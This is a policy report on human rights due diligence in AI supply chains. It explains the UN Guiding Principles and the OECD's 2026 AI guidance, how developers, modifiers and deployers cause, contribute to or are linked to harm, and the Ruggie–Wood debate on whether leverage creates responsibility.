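# Human Rights Due Diligence Across the AI Model Supply Chain

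## What is human rights due diligence, and who is in an AI supply chain?

Human rights due diligence is the ongoing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and reports harm to people's rights connected with its business. International standards call such harm an "adverse impact", whether it has already happened (actual) or may happen (potential). AI puts familiar rights at risk. A chatbot that leaks personal data affects privacy, a biased hiring tool affects equal treatment at work, and a faulty benefits system can leave a family without income. Due diligence is complicated in AI because several companies usually stand between a model's development and the person it harms, and each can blame another.

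### The UN Guiding Principles

The main international reference point is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed that June. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor and the UN's special representative on business and human rights, developed them over six years of research and consultation. Their three parts, known as pillars, are the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy.

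States must protect people against human rights abuse by others, including companies. That means taking appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse through policy, legislation, regulation and the courts. A state is not responsible for every abuse by a private company, but it can breach its obligations under international law if it fails to take those steps.

Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and address any harm they are involved in. This applies to start-ups as much as to multinationals, although a start-up's procedures can be simpler. The responsibility covers all internationally recognised rights, at a minimum those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two international covenants that put the Declaration into treaty form, and the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental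 rights at work. To meet it, a company needs a public policy commitment, a due diligence process and a way to remedy harm it brings about. How much it must do depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it, or is only directly linked to it through a business relationship.

The remaining pillar concerns people who have already suffered harm. States must provide them with effective courts and other complaint bodies, and companies should run or join complaint procedures. The United Nations expects these procedures to be ones that people know about, trust and can use. AI makes that harder, because a job applicant who does not know that software ranked their application has little reason to complain.

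The responsibility to respect is a standard of conduct and not in itself law. Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them and generally place no direct duties on companies, and the Guiding Principles state that nothing in them creates new obligations in international law. National law determines whether a company has to pay damages or a fine, and the United Nations treats that as a separate question from whether the company has met its responsibility. A company can fall short of its responsibility without breaking any law, for instance by selling a discriminatory hiring tool in a country that has no rules against one. It can also carry out due diligence and still lose in court. Due diligence should help it show that it took reasonable care, but gives no automatic immunity.

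The United Nations human rights office refused to call the standard voluntary in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014). It noted that many countries already have laws covering some of the same ground, that companies write human rights terms into contracts that courts can enforce, and that employees, customers and investors can punish a company that ignores the standard. Some legislatures have since made parts of due diligence legally binding, though it is hard to say how far those laws apply to AI.

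### The six steps

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, divides due diligence into six steps. The steps come from its guidelines for multinational companies, which cover the environment, corruption and consumer protection as well as human rights. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) applies the same steps to AI.

Take an imaginary software company that sells employers a tool for ranking job applications. If it followed the kinds of action that the OECD recommends, its due diligence might run like this:

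1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management systems. The company puts a senior manager in charge of the tool's effects on applicants, keeps a register of its AI systems, and gives sales staff a way to report worries about a customer.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm. Every new product goes through a short questionnaire. The OECD names CV-sorting among potentially high-risk uses, so this one gets a closer look: the company tests the rankings for bias and consults trade unions, applicants' groups and outside experts.
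3. Cease, prevent and mitigate harm. Suppose the tests show that the tool marks down people who took time out to raise children. The company corrects the training data and holds back the release until the fault is under control.
4. Track implementation and results. Once employers are using the tool, the company checks whether the correction has held, and whether the rankings have drifted as the jobs and the applicants change.
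5. Communicate. It publishes the tool's limits, the uses for which it is unsuitable, the serious risks it found and what it did about them.
6. Provide for or cooperate in remediation. If an earlier version turned people away unfairly, the company works with employers to have a person look at those applications again, and to compensate applicants who lost a job they should have had.

The OECD intends the numbered steps to run at the same time and inform one another. For example, a complaint under step six is new evidence for step two. The OECD also wants companies to consult the people at risk at every step, and describes the process as a standard of improvement, not perfection.

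Human rights due diligence differs from ordinary corporate risk management in that it looks at risks to people. A ranking tool that discards good job candidates may cost its seller nothing, since employers never see whom they missed and candidates never find out why they were rejected. A seller that looked only at lawsuits and lost sales could reasonably conclude that there was no problem.

### What to deal with first

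Few companies can address every harm at once. Under Principle 24 of the Guiding Principles, a company that has to choose should start with the harms that are most severe or that could not be repaired if it delayed.

The severity of a harm depends on how grave it is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and how hard it is to restore them to their previous situation (irremediability). Compensation counts as repair only as far as money can restore what the person had before. The OECD's AI example of scale is a system that determines the length of prison sentences. Its example of scope is biased recommendations in a welfare service that lead to thousands of families losing financial aid, and its example of irremediability is a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the United Nations' interpretive guide, explains that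 a harm can count as severe on any one of these elements.

The two organisations differ somewhat on how much likelihood matters. The OECD judges the significance of a risk by its severity and likelihood together. If an AI system carries one unlikely but very severe risk and another that is likely but milder, the companies developing it should show that they are monitoring both and can respond to whichever they consider more significant at the time. The United Nations treats severity as the main factor, so a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower priority.

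For example, a chatbot might often produce violent stories and, very rarely, encourage a user towards suicide. On the UN's reading, the company acts on the suicide risk first, however rare it is. The OECD's wording leaves the company more room to begin with the violent stories. The UN's reading seems safer for AI products with a mass audience, because a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily.

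A company that deals with the worst harms first is still expected to address the others afterwards. Both organisations also accept that a company with very many business relationships cannot examine each one, and may start with the general areas where the risk is greatest. The OECD considers this essential for general-purpose AI, because a single model may connect its developer to harm through hundreds or thousands of customers. For the process to be credible, the OECD expects the company to be open about its criteria and to involve the people at risk in setting them.

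### The companies in the chain

The company that sells the imaginary ranking tool probably built it on other firms' work. Suppliers of data and computing collected or labeled training material, made chips, or rented out cloud servers. A developer used those inputs to train a foundation model, a general model that others can build on. The software company then trained that model further on past job applications, a process called fine-tuning, which makes the company a modifier. The employer that uses the tool to rank candidates is the deployer. The applicant, at the end of the chain, deals only with the employer, had no say in the choice of tool, and may never learn the developer's name.

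One company can hold several roles in an AI supply chain. A company that trains a model may also use it to screen its own job applicants, which makes it both developer and deployer, and a cloud company may rent servers to a developer while competing with it as a developer itself. The OECD describes the roles as overlapping and asks companies with several roles to fit their due diligence to each one. It is therefore more useful to ask what a company did in relation to a particular harm than what kind of company it is. The OECD adds that each company should do its own part and not shift its responsibility to others, but this does not settle how large each part is.

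The way a developer supplies its model affects what it can know and do afterwards. Three arrangements matter here.

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Whoever runs the service can filter requests, cap their number, watch for misuse and close accounts.

In a private installation, a copy of the model runs on computers the customer controls. Banks, hospitals and government agencies may want this to keep control of confidential data. The developer still has a contract with the customer and may supply updates, but it usually does not see individual requests unless the customer agrees to share them.

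Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run or alter the model without further contact with the developer. The developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but the OECD notes that such terms may be hard to enforce for fully downloadable systems. The developer also has no practical way to recall the copies.

These differences affect a company's leverage, meaning its ability to change another organisation's harmful conduct. They also affect the more basic work of step two, because a developer will struggle to assess harms it cannot see.

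### The OECD guidance on AI

Two OECD committees, one for digital policy and one for investment, approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026, and the OECD published it on 19 February. According to the OECD, all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the guidance.

The guidance sorts companies by activity into three groups. Group 1 supplies inputs such as data, code, computing and finance. Group 2 designs, builds, adapts, releases or operates AI systems, and includes most developers and modifiers. Group 3 uses AI in its own operations, products or services, whatever the industry. The OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available, whereas in the EU's AI Act a "deployer" is an organisation that uses one. This report uses "deployer" in the Act's sense, which corresponds roughly to Group 3.

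The guidance is voluntary. The OECD keeps it distinct from legal liability and warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for complying with any statute. Any person or organisation can still bring a case against a company to a National Contact Point, an office maintained by each government that adheres to the OECD's guidelines for multinationals. These offices can draw on the AI guidance when they handle a case. They offer mediation and must issue a final statement, but they cannot order a company to pay.

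Much of the OECD document consists of cross-references to other AI frameworks, which show where due diligence adds to them. The OECD lists related provisions in 18 frameworks for step one, on policies and management, but in only seven for step six, on remediation. The EU's AI Act is not among the seven. The OECD identifies remedy and the involvement of affected people as the areas that other frameworks treat less fully.

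Critics object mainly to what the guidance leaves out. OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, was disappointed that the final text does not describe, with examples, the range of harms that AI can do to people and the environment. It also wanted a clear warning about repressive governments that use AI. The OECD's trade union advisory committee (TUAC) made a similar complaint on the day of publication, in *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. It argued that specific risks and recommendations would have let unions compare a company's practice with the standard and press the company to close the gap.

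The omission was deliberate. The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says it chose this to keep the text "evergreen" as knowledge of AI risks and policy views develop. Each company is to identify its own priorities based on its circumstances, with the help of the many existing lists.

The critics overstate their case in places. The guidance names high-risk uses, from credit scoring to asylum decisions, and one of its scenarios concerns a company that uses AI surveillance to dismiss workers it suspects of organising a union. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, thinks companies should use the guidance despite the criticism, because no other government-backed framework covers the whole chain. But the critics' central objection has force. Although the union scenario shows when a seller shares responsibility, it gives the employer no guidance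 on surveillance at work. A company that draws up its own list of risks can also leave off risks it would rather not address.

The OECD's reason is a good reason to avoid a closed list, but a weaker one for offering no detailed advice on harms that researchers have already documented. The OECD could put that advice in a supplement and revise it as knowledge improves. It has promised a similar resource, an online tool with updates on new frameworks and use cases, and OECD Watch intends to press for the tool to cover the leading risks first.

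## When does a company cause, contribute to or have a link to a harm?

A company that causes or contributes to a harm should help to repair it. A company linked to a harm only through a customer or supplier has no such duty, but it should still try to stop the harm. Much of the argument about AI supply chains is therefore about whether the developer, the modifier and the deployer each cause a harm, contribute to it or are only linked to it.

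### The three degrees of involvement

Under Principle 13 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities, and address any that occurs. It should also try to prevent or mitigate harm that is directly linked to its operations, products or services by its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to that harm. The United Nations counts omissions as activities, so a company can contribute to harm by failing to act.

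The Principles do not define the three degrees in detail. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, explained them more fully in June 2017, when it answered questions from BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks. OHCHR's tests are written for banks but suit other companies that supply products or services to many customers.

A company causes a harm when its own acts or omissions are enough to bring it about. OHCHR's example is a bank that discriminates against women or racial minorities in hiring.

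A company contributes to a harm when it acts alongside others, or through someone else such as a client, in a way that makes the harm more likely. For instance, a bank might advise a client to cut costs on a construction project even though the cuts make the project much more likely to destroy the livelihoods of people nearby.

A company is directly linked to a harm when a business relationship connects its product or service with the harm, but the company neither caused nor contributed to it. Doing business with whoever did the harm is not enough. Suppose a landlord uses an AI model to write advertisements, and personally turns away tenants because of their ethnicity. The model has nothing to do with the discrimination, so its developer is not linked to it. A link can extend beyond the immediate customer. If the landlord had used the model to choose tenants, the developer would not avoid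 a link just because it had sold access to a software company and never dealt with the landlord.

The OECD uses the same three degrees but adds that a contribution must be "substantial", which excludes minor or trivial ones. The Guiding Principles contain no such threshold. OHCHR thinks the difference matters little in practice, because conduct with only a trivial effect on a client's decisions would not make the harm more likely.

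| Involvement | Test | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Its own conduct is enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and repair what has already happened |
| Contribute | Its conduct produces the harm together with the conduct of others, or leads, helps or encourages someone else to do it | Stop or prevent its contribution, repair its share of the harm, and use its leverage to reduce the rest |
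| Directly linked | A business relationship connects its operations, products or services to the harm, without any contribution | Use its leverage to get the harm prevented or reduced; it may help with repair but does not have to |

Principle 22 sets out the duty to repair harm that a company has caused or contributed to. OHCHR gives no formula for dividing the cost among contributors. They should settle their shares case by case, with a mediator or a court if they cannot agree. The company most directly involved should carry the main responsibility. A willing contributor need not pay for everyone, since that would give the others a reason to deny their part. This is fair between companies, but it can leave the injured person without full compensation if the company most responsible is bankrupt or abroad.

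Principle 22 also relies on companies to recognise their own involvement, so in practice each company makes the first decision about whether it caused, contributed to or is linked to a harm. A company that denies having contributed is not expected to pay until a court or another binding process requires it to, although it should cooperate with that process in good faith.

### The OECD's scenarios

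The OECD illustrates the three degrees with invented companies. Company V develops a generative AI model and runs it as a service. Without properly informing users, it trains the model partly on private data they provide when they subscribe or type prompts. The model then leaks private data in its answers. The OECD concludes that Company V causes the harm to privacy.

This is an easy case because Company V is both developer and deployer, so no other company's decision comes between its conduct and the harm. If a clinic had handed over patient records for training and the model had later revealed them, the harm would have depended on decisions by both organisations, and each would have contributed to it.

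Company X sells a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails, laptop programs and internal messages, and flags behaviour such as frequent negative statements about the employer. Company A buys the system for its warehouse and uses the results in deciding to dismiss employees it believes are organising a union. Before the purchase, Company A had reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. The OECD finds that Company X contributes to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to do harm, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and Company A's record made harm more likely.

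In a variation, a university gets the same system for a study of worker productivity, but also uses it to monitor its own staff without their informed consent. The OECD finds that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the university's reported use was unlikely to cause harm and the university was not a foreseeably high-risk customer. The OECD does not say whether Company X is directly linked to the harm, but by the OECD's definition it should be, since a business relationship connects its product to the harm. Company X would then owe the staff no compensation, but should press the university to stop.

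The product is identical in both versions and lacks the same safeguards, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the customer and its stated purpose. This is a little uncomfortable, because a system that flags complaints about an employer is risky in a university too, and a consent notice that every monitored employee had to accept might have protected workers in both places. The OECD's conclusion is reasonable for a product supplied for a limited study, but it does not imply that a company can design its product carelessly if it chooses its customers well.

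Changing the facts of the warehouse case shows how much each one matters:

- **Intended use.** If Company X sold a tool that reported only average productivity for each team, Company A would have had to misuse it to find union organisers, and the case for contribution would be much weaker.
- **Safeguards.** Suppose the system deleted private messages and refused to rank individuals by their opinions. If Company A had found a way round these limits, Company X could argue that it had done what it reasonably could.
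- **The customer's record.** If Company A had no history of union busting, one of the OECD's reasons would disappear. Company X would still have designed a product whose normal use was likely to do harm.
- **Foreseeability.** The OECD expects companies to consider misuse that they could reasonably foresee as well as the intended use. One of its examples of a foreseeable harm is a product whose function resembles that of other AI systems that bad actors have repeatedly misused. Company X could not rely on its own clean record if employers had already turned its competitors' products against unions.

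In the remaining scenario, Company Y is developing an AI system to detect a form of skin cancer and buys a dataset from Company B, whose workers label thousands of images, some of them graphic. Many workers report damage to their mental health. Company B offers them no mental health support and no system for raising concerns, and local law gives them little protection. The OECD finds that Company Y is directly linked to the harm through its supplier, but does not cause or contribute to it.

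The OECD does not say whether Company Y made any checks before buying the data. If Company Y skipped an obvious check, it might have been contributing to the harm from the start, by the reasoning applied to Company X.

### How a link becomes a contribution

The OECD warns that if Company Y keeps buying from Company B and takes no steps to reduce the risk, its link to the harm may become a contribution over time. OHCHR describes the same shift for a bank that learns of a continuing abuse by a client. The bank could raise the problem with the client's board, persuade other lenders to do the same, or refuse further finance until the client corrects it. If the bank takes no such steps, it could eventually count as helping the abuse to continue.

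A company may at first have no reason to expect a harm. Once it knows about the harm, continuing to supply or buy on the same terms is a new decision that helps the harm continue. The company therefore seems to owe repair for the harm that continued after it should have acted, but not for what happened before.

Neither organisation sets a deadline. When a company is deciding whether to end a relationship it depends on, the United Nations expects it to look for change sooner if the abuse is more severe. It would make sense to judge inaction the same way. A few months' delay might be tolerable when a customer has poor privacy notices, but inexcusable when a customer uses the product to track down dissidents.

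A company can meet the standard even if outsiders find a problem before it does. OHCHR accepts that a business with many clients will miss some risks, if it can show that it took reasonable steps to look for them. Once it learns of the harm, it has to work out how it is involved and respond, and it may need to change its monitoring. A company that takes reasonable steps without success generally remains linked to the harm. It should still consider ending the relationship, and if it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to address the harm.

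A company's involvement in a harm can also decrease. If Company X added safeguards and stopped serving Company A, it would no longer contribute to future harm, but it would still have to help repair the harm to the workers already dismissed.

### The 2017 dispute over banks

The boundary between a link and a contribution became a subject of public dispute in 2017. That January, the Thun Group, an informal group of banks including Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, published a paper on how the Guiding Principles apply to corporate and investment banking. The *Discussion Paper on the Implications of UN Guiding Principles 13 & 17* argued that a bank would generally not cause or contribute to harm from its clients' operations, because such harm does not arise from the bank's own activities. At most, the bank would be directly linked to the harm, so it would have no duty to remedy it.

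The banks also proposed a measure they called proximity, based on the type of financial product. A loan for a particular mine would put the bank in high proximity to abuses there, while a general loan to the mine's parent company would put it in low proximity. They added that poor due diligence might lead a bank to a bad decision, and in some cases amount to a failure to respect human rights, but would not make the bank responsible for the client's harm.

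John Ruggie, who had developed the Guiding Principles, objected within weeks. In Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, he wrote that nothing in the Principles supported the banks' reading. A company can contribute to harm by a third party, and a continuum runs between contribution and linkage. He named three factors that help to place a company on it:

1. how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm;
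2. how far it could or should have known about the harm;
3. the quality of any steps it took to mitigate the harm.

Ruggie tested the banks' position with the example of a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe human rights abuses. The bank should investigate very thoroughly and impose strict conditions if it lends. If it lends without doing either, it is contributing to any harm that follows, even though the loan is not tied to a particular prison. Ruggie also noted that the hypothetical banks in the Thun Group's own case studies gathered information, put pressure on clients or turned down business, as if they could be found to have contributed to harm. The paper had ruled out that possibility by definition.

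OHCHR's advice to BankTrack followed in June and agreed with Ruggie on the main point. OHCHR had already taken this position in an earlier letter, which BankTrack's *OECD releases letters clarifying banks' human rights responsibilities* quotes. The letter gave the example of a bank that finances a project that will displace communities, without safeguards. Under the 2017 advice, such a bank contributes to the harm if it knew or should have known about the risk of displacement and did nothing to get its client to prevent it.

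The same advice also limits a supplier's responsibility. OHCHR judges contribution by what the bank did or failed to do, so harm alone does not establish it. Otherwise a bank would contribute to every harm connected with its loans, however careful it had been, which OHCHR considers unreasonable. A bank that knows of a risk and takes reasonable steps against it is in principle only linked to any harm that results.

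The banks partly conceded at their June meeting, accepting that a bank could contribute to harm by providing financial services, though they thought this rare, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report of the Thun Group of Banks' annual meeting*. The revised version of the Thun Group of Banks' *Paper on the Implications of UN Guiding Principles 13b & 17*, from December 2017, allows for contribution "under exceptional circumstances". BankTrack's *Banks and human rights* criticised the banks for leaving unchanged three case studies that Ruggie thought could amount to contribution.

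Two claims in the revised paper are also hard to reconcile. The banks argue that a bank with sound due diligence is more likely to be linked to a harm than to contribute to it. They also keep the claim, now qualified with "generally", that insufficient due diligence does not make a bank responsible for a client's harm. But if sound due diligence helps keep a bank in the linked category, a bank with insufficient due diligence must sometimes be contributing to the harm.

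By the end of 2017, both the banks and their critics accepted that the supplier of a general-purpose service can contribute to harm a customer does with it, but they disagreed about how often this happens. The developer of a general AI model is in some ways like a bank that makes a general loan, since both supply something with many legitimate uses and leave the customer to choose among them. A developer therefore cannot rule out having contributed to a harm just because its model is general-purpose.

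The comparison works less well for faults in the product itself because a model, unlike money, can carry the same bias into every product that other companies build on it. A developer can therefore contribute to harm through a defect in its model as well as through a poor choice of customer.

OHCHR B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, also applied the three factors to technology in *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020). *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), a guide to generative AI from the sustainability consultancy BSR, summarises B-Tech's examples. A company may facilitate harm by customising a product in a way that makes misuse easier, or by supplying a component that becomes critical to a harmful use. It may encourage harm by knowingly using biased training data. It may also contribute by failing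 to act on a harm it knew or should have known about, for instance by never prohibiting dangerous uses.

The critical component example has to be read with the other factors, because on its own it would make the developer of a foundation model a contributor to nearly every harmful use. The model is a critical component of almost everything that other companies build with it. BSR considers a developer only linked to the harm when bad actors get around the robust protections on its general chatbot to run disinformation campaigns. A data supplier that knowingly sells a developer datasets full of discriminatory material contributes to the resulting discrimination. BSR concedes that the line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it can be blurred.

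### Three AI cases

None of the OECD's scenarios involves a general model that reaches the injured person through another company, although this arrangement is common in AI. The following hypothetical cases apply the tests to it.

**Tenant screening.** A developer offers hosted access to a general-purpose model. A software company uses it to build a product that scores rental applications, and a landlord rejects the applicants with the lowest scores. The product gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names.

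The landlord's decision and the faulty score produce the harm together, so the landlord and the software company are both likely to be contributing to it. The software company designed its product to score tenants, and discrimination is an obvious risk. The company could defend itself only by showing that it had tested properly for bias and that the fault was hard to find.

Whether the developer contributed to the harm or is only linked to it depends on what it knew and did. It would probably be only linked if it had tested the model for this kind of bias, told customers what it found, and required those working in housing to test their own products. It would be contributing if it had advertised the model for tenant screening without testing it, or had found the bias and kept quiet.

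A developer that never tested for the bias is harder to classify. The OECD's examples of high-risk uses include decisions about access to essential services, such as credit scoring. Housing is similar enough that a company selling a model to all kinds of businesses should expect someone to use it there. A large developer that failed to test for the bias would probably be contributing to the harm. This is less certain for a small developer, since the standards adjust due diligence to a company's resources.

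**Surveillance with an open-weight model.** A developer publishes an open-weight model that can interpret images and text. A company it has never dealt with downloads the model, trains it further to identify political activists from camera footage and social media posts, and sells the modified model to a police force, which uses it to make unlawful arrests.

The developer probably has a business relationship with the surveillance company, and so may at least be linked to the harm. The United Nations defines business relationships to include entities in a company's value chain, and the OECD counts the distribution of open-source software among the activities its guidance covers. The developer's inability to control the copies would not rule out a link, because OHCHR treats a lack of leverage as a limit on what a company can do about a harm, not as proof that the company is uninvolved.

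Whether the developer contributed to the harm would depend mostly on the release itself. A model with ordinary image and language abilities has many harmless uses, and its developer would probably be linked to the harm rather than contributing to it if it had assessed the risks and taken sensible precautions. The developer would more likely have contributed if it had trained the model to identify faces, knew that security agencies were using similar models against activists, and published it anyway. The surveillance company remains responsible for its own further training and sales.

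Inaction after the release of an open-weight model is less likely to turn the developer's link to a harm into a contribution, because the developer can do little by then. It could publish a warning or change its next model, but it cannot withdraw the old one. A developer that gives up control therefore has fewer later chances to fail, and may seem to carry less responsibility than one that keeps its model on its own servers. To avoid rewarding that choice, the assessment before release has to be more demanding for open-weight models, since it may be the only useful opportunity to prevent harm.

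**Continued service after reports of abuse.** A debt collection company uses a hosted model to write messages to debtors. A consumer organisation publishes dozens of the messages, which falsely threaten arrest, and sends the evidence to the developer. The developer keeps serving the company and changes nothing.

Until then, the developer may have been only linked to the harm, if it had made reasonable checks on a customer in a business with a history of intimidation. After the report, it knows what its model is producing and for whom. It could investigate, demand that the messages stop, block that kind of request, or suspend the account. If it does none of these, it is contributing to the harm and should help repair it for people who received threats after it should have acted.

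This is the clearest of the three cases. A bank may already have paid out its loan when it learns of an abuse, while a developer with hosted access provides its service again with every message. A competitor's anonymous complaint would be enough evidence to justify an inquiry but not an immediate suspension. If the developer demanded changes and the collection company deceived it, the developer would have a good argument that it remained only linked to the harm.

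### Is "substantial" too vague for general-purpose models?

A developer with thousands of customers could fairly object that it cannot tell from the OECD's test whether it has contributed to a harm. "Substantial" might refer to how much of the work the product did, in which case almost any harmful use of a model would qualify, because the model wrote the message or produced the score. Or it might refer to how much the developer's decisions increased the chance of harm. Few contributions would then be substantial, because a developer could reply that the customer would otherwise have used a competitor's model.

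The vagueness also affects injured people. Unlike a link, contribution brings a duty to repair, so a company in doubt has a financial reason to call itself linked. For example, the Thun Group's banks classified three case studies in their paper as linkage, but Ruggie thought all three could amount to contribution, depending on further facts. A tenant or debtor who disagrees with a company's classification has to find a body willing to hear the dispute, and often has no access to the developer's records.

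One reply is that a more precise rule would probably be worse. OHCHR says an exhaustive checklist is impossible. A rule that general-purpose products create only a link would be clear, but it would excuse the bank in the private prison example and the developer that ignores reports about the debt collector. A rule that made developers contributors to every harmful use would also be clear, but it would remove much of their incentive to be careful.

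OHCHR's focus on conduct also answers part of the objection. It favours the reading based on how far the developer's decisions made the harm more likely, and it makes the company's knowledge and precautions relevant. A developer cannot predict everything that thousands of customers will do, but it can know which uses it advertises, what its tests found, which customers it checked and how it handled complaints. The argument that a competitor would have supplied the customer anyway is weak on this approach, because every supplier could make it and then none would be responsible.

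The reply works better for prevention than for remedy. A developer should test its model, restrict dangerous uses and investigate reports whether it is contributing to a harm or only linked to it, so it does not need to know its exact category to do these things. Once someone has been hurt, however, whether the developer owes them anything depends on the category, and the vagueness becomes a serious problem. The OECD could reduce it by adding scenarios about general-purpose models to its planned online tool, including one in which the developer had only general warnings that its model was biased.

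## What is leverage, and does having it create a responsibility?

The United Nations' commentary on Principle 19 of its Guiding Principles defines leverage as a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing a harm. When a developer leaves others to apply its model, leverage is often its only way to protect people from what those others do with it.

A company can have leverage over another without owning or legally controlling it. A shop that buys most of a small factory's output, for example, may be able to change how the factory treats its workers. A developer whose contract forbids some use of its model, by contrast, may have little leverage if it cannot detect that use. Shift, a non-profit that advises companies on the Guiding Principles, says in *Using Leverage in Business Relationships to Reduce Human Rights Risks* that even a commercially dominant company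 faces many questions about which forms of leverage will work best.

### The steps under Principle 19

Suppose an insurer uses a developer's model to review claims for disability payments. The insurer has instructed the model to look for reasons to refuse, and many disabled people lose money they should have received. The developer tested its model properly and had no reason to suspect the instructions, so it is only linked to the harm. Once it finds out, the commentary to Principle 19 would take it through these steps:

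1. **Use the leverage it has.** The developer could show the insurer the evidence, demand that a person review every refusal, and warn that it will end the contract if nothing changes.
2. **Increase its leverage if it has too little.** The United Nations suggests offering help or other incentives, or working with others. The developer could lend the insurer engineers to test the system, or approach the insurance regulator.
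3. **Consider leaving if it cannot get enough leverage.** Before deciding, it should look for credible evidence of the harm that leaving might do. The insurer might switch to a worse model, or stop paying claims while it looks for a replacement.
4. **If the relationship is crucial and the company stays, account for that.** For as long as the abuse continues, the company should be able to show its efforts to reduce the harm, and should accept any damage to its reputation, financial loss or legal liability that follows from staying.

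The United Nations commentary says a relationship could be crucial if it provides something essential to the company's business for which no reasonable alternative source exists. This describes the insurer's dependence on a model better than the developer's dependence on the insurer's money. A very large customer might still count as crucial, since the commentary does not present its description as complete. But it offers little support for a developer that keeps serving the insurer only because the account is profitable.

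Leverage tends to be greatest before a contract is signed, when the customer still wants something. The OECD advises companies to write their expectations into contracts and to tie rewards, such as long-term deals and future orders, to good conduct. Later, a company can raise its concerns with the other side's operational staff, senior managers or board, take them to regulators, or say privately or publicly that it may leave.

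### Ruggie's argument against "sphere of influence"

The steps above cover what a linked company should do with its leverage, but not whether leverage can make a company responsible in the first place. People disputed that question before the Guiding Principles existed.

In 2000 the UN Global Compact, an initiative in which companies commit to ten principles of responsible conduct, asked its members to apply the principles within their "sphere of influence". This sphere was usually drawn as a set of concentric circles, with employees at the centre, then suppliers, the marketplace, the community and governments. Influence, and presumably responsibility, weakened towards the outside. A 2003 draft of UN norms for transnational companies went further and used the idea to define the scope of companies' legal obligations.

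Ruggie (2008), in *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of Influence" and "Complicity"*, concluded that the phrase was a useful metaphor but a poor test of responsibility. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. "Influence" has two meanings. It can mean impact, where a company's own activities or relationships are causing harm, or leverage over someone else who is causing harm or could prevent it.
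2. Making a company responsible wherever it has leverage assumes that "can implies ought", in other words that anyone able to help has a duty to do so.
3. This cannot be right, because companies would then be responsible for harms in which they had no part.
4. Leverage alone therefore cannot determine which harms a company is responsible for. That depends on the harms that result from its activities and the relationships connected to them.

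Ruggie also worried that a government could neglect its own duties in the hope that public pressure would make a company take them over. His 2010 report to the UN Human Rights Council described a large, profitable company in a small, poor country that has to take on more and more social and even governing functions. Nobody elected the company, and its work gives the state less reason to build up its own services. Similarly, a large AI developer with a duty to act against every wrong its customers commit would be setting rules for lenders, newspapers and police forces in many countries, without being accountable to voters there.

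He was just as critical of some narrower tests. A test of physical closeness is misleading because an internet company that violates its users' privacy can endanger people on the other side of the world. A test of legal control would let a company ignore suppliers it does not own, and a test of direct causation would leave out companies that indirectly help an abuse happen.

In his main 2008 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Ruggie accepted that leverage could fall within a company's responsibility "in particular circumstances", and he had no objection to companies using it voluntarily. But ability sometimes seems to create a duty, which is a difficulty for his argument. Someone who could easily pull a drowning child out of the water ought to do so, even if they had nothing to do with the child falling in.

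### Wood's argument for leverage as a source of responsibility

Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, started from rescues of this kind. Stepan Wood, a Canadian law professor, agreed with Ruggie that ability is not enough by itself. A prosperous Canadian company with no business in Cambodia does not owe help to Cambodian children merely because it could afford to give it. But he argued that leverage can create a responsibility when other conditions are present:

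1. People can be responsible for harm to which they did not contribute. Parents may have to answer for what their young children do, and a bystander may have a duty to rescue a stranger.
2. In a rescue, ability helps to create the duty. A person who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning baby.
3. The duty to rescue falls on total strangers, which is why it covers only emergencies in which helping costs little. If a duty falls only on those who already have a connection with the situation, it can fairly cover less urgent harm and ask for more effort.
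4. A company therefore has a responsibility to use its leverage when it has a morally significant connection with the situation, can make an appreciable difference, can do so at modest cost, and the threat to someone's rights is substantial.

The connection can be a relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or it can come through the company's products. Wood gives the example of a company whose glue children sniff to get high. The company may have no dealings with the children, but it has a stronger responsibility to act than a company that does not make glue.

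Wood thinks a company has to make a reasonable effort but does not have to succeed. It should do more when its connection, its ability to act and the threat to people's rights are greater, and less when the cost is high. He does not think a company that contributed nothing to the harm should have to repair it.

This answers much of Ruggie's worry about companies turning into governments, because a company has no duty towards people and problems it has no connection to. It works less well for the developer of a general-purpose model. A mining company has connections with a few regions and a few kinds of abuse, while a developer may have customers in nearly every industry and country, so requiring a connection rules out very little. Wood could reply that most of these connections are weak and call for only a little effort, such as a monitored complaints address. That seems reasonable for each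 customer, but the effort could add up to a lot across thousands of them.

Vagueness is the practical objection Wood takes most seriously. Words such as "significant", "appreciable", "modest" and "substantial" leave companies to guess where their duty begins. He replies that companies already work with such words in negligence law and financial disclosure, and that the "direct link" in the Guiding Principles also has an arbitrary cutoff. This reply is fair for a standard that requires only effort, but it would be much weaker if a company had to pay compensation whenever it fell on the wrong side of the line.

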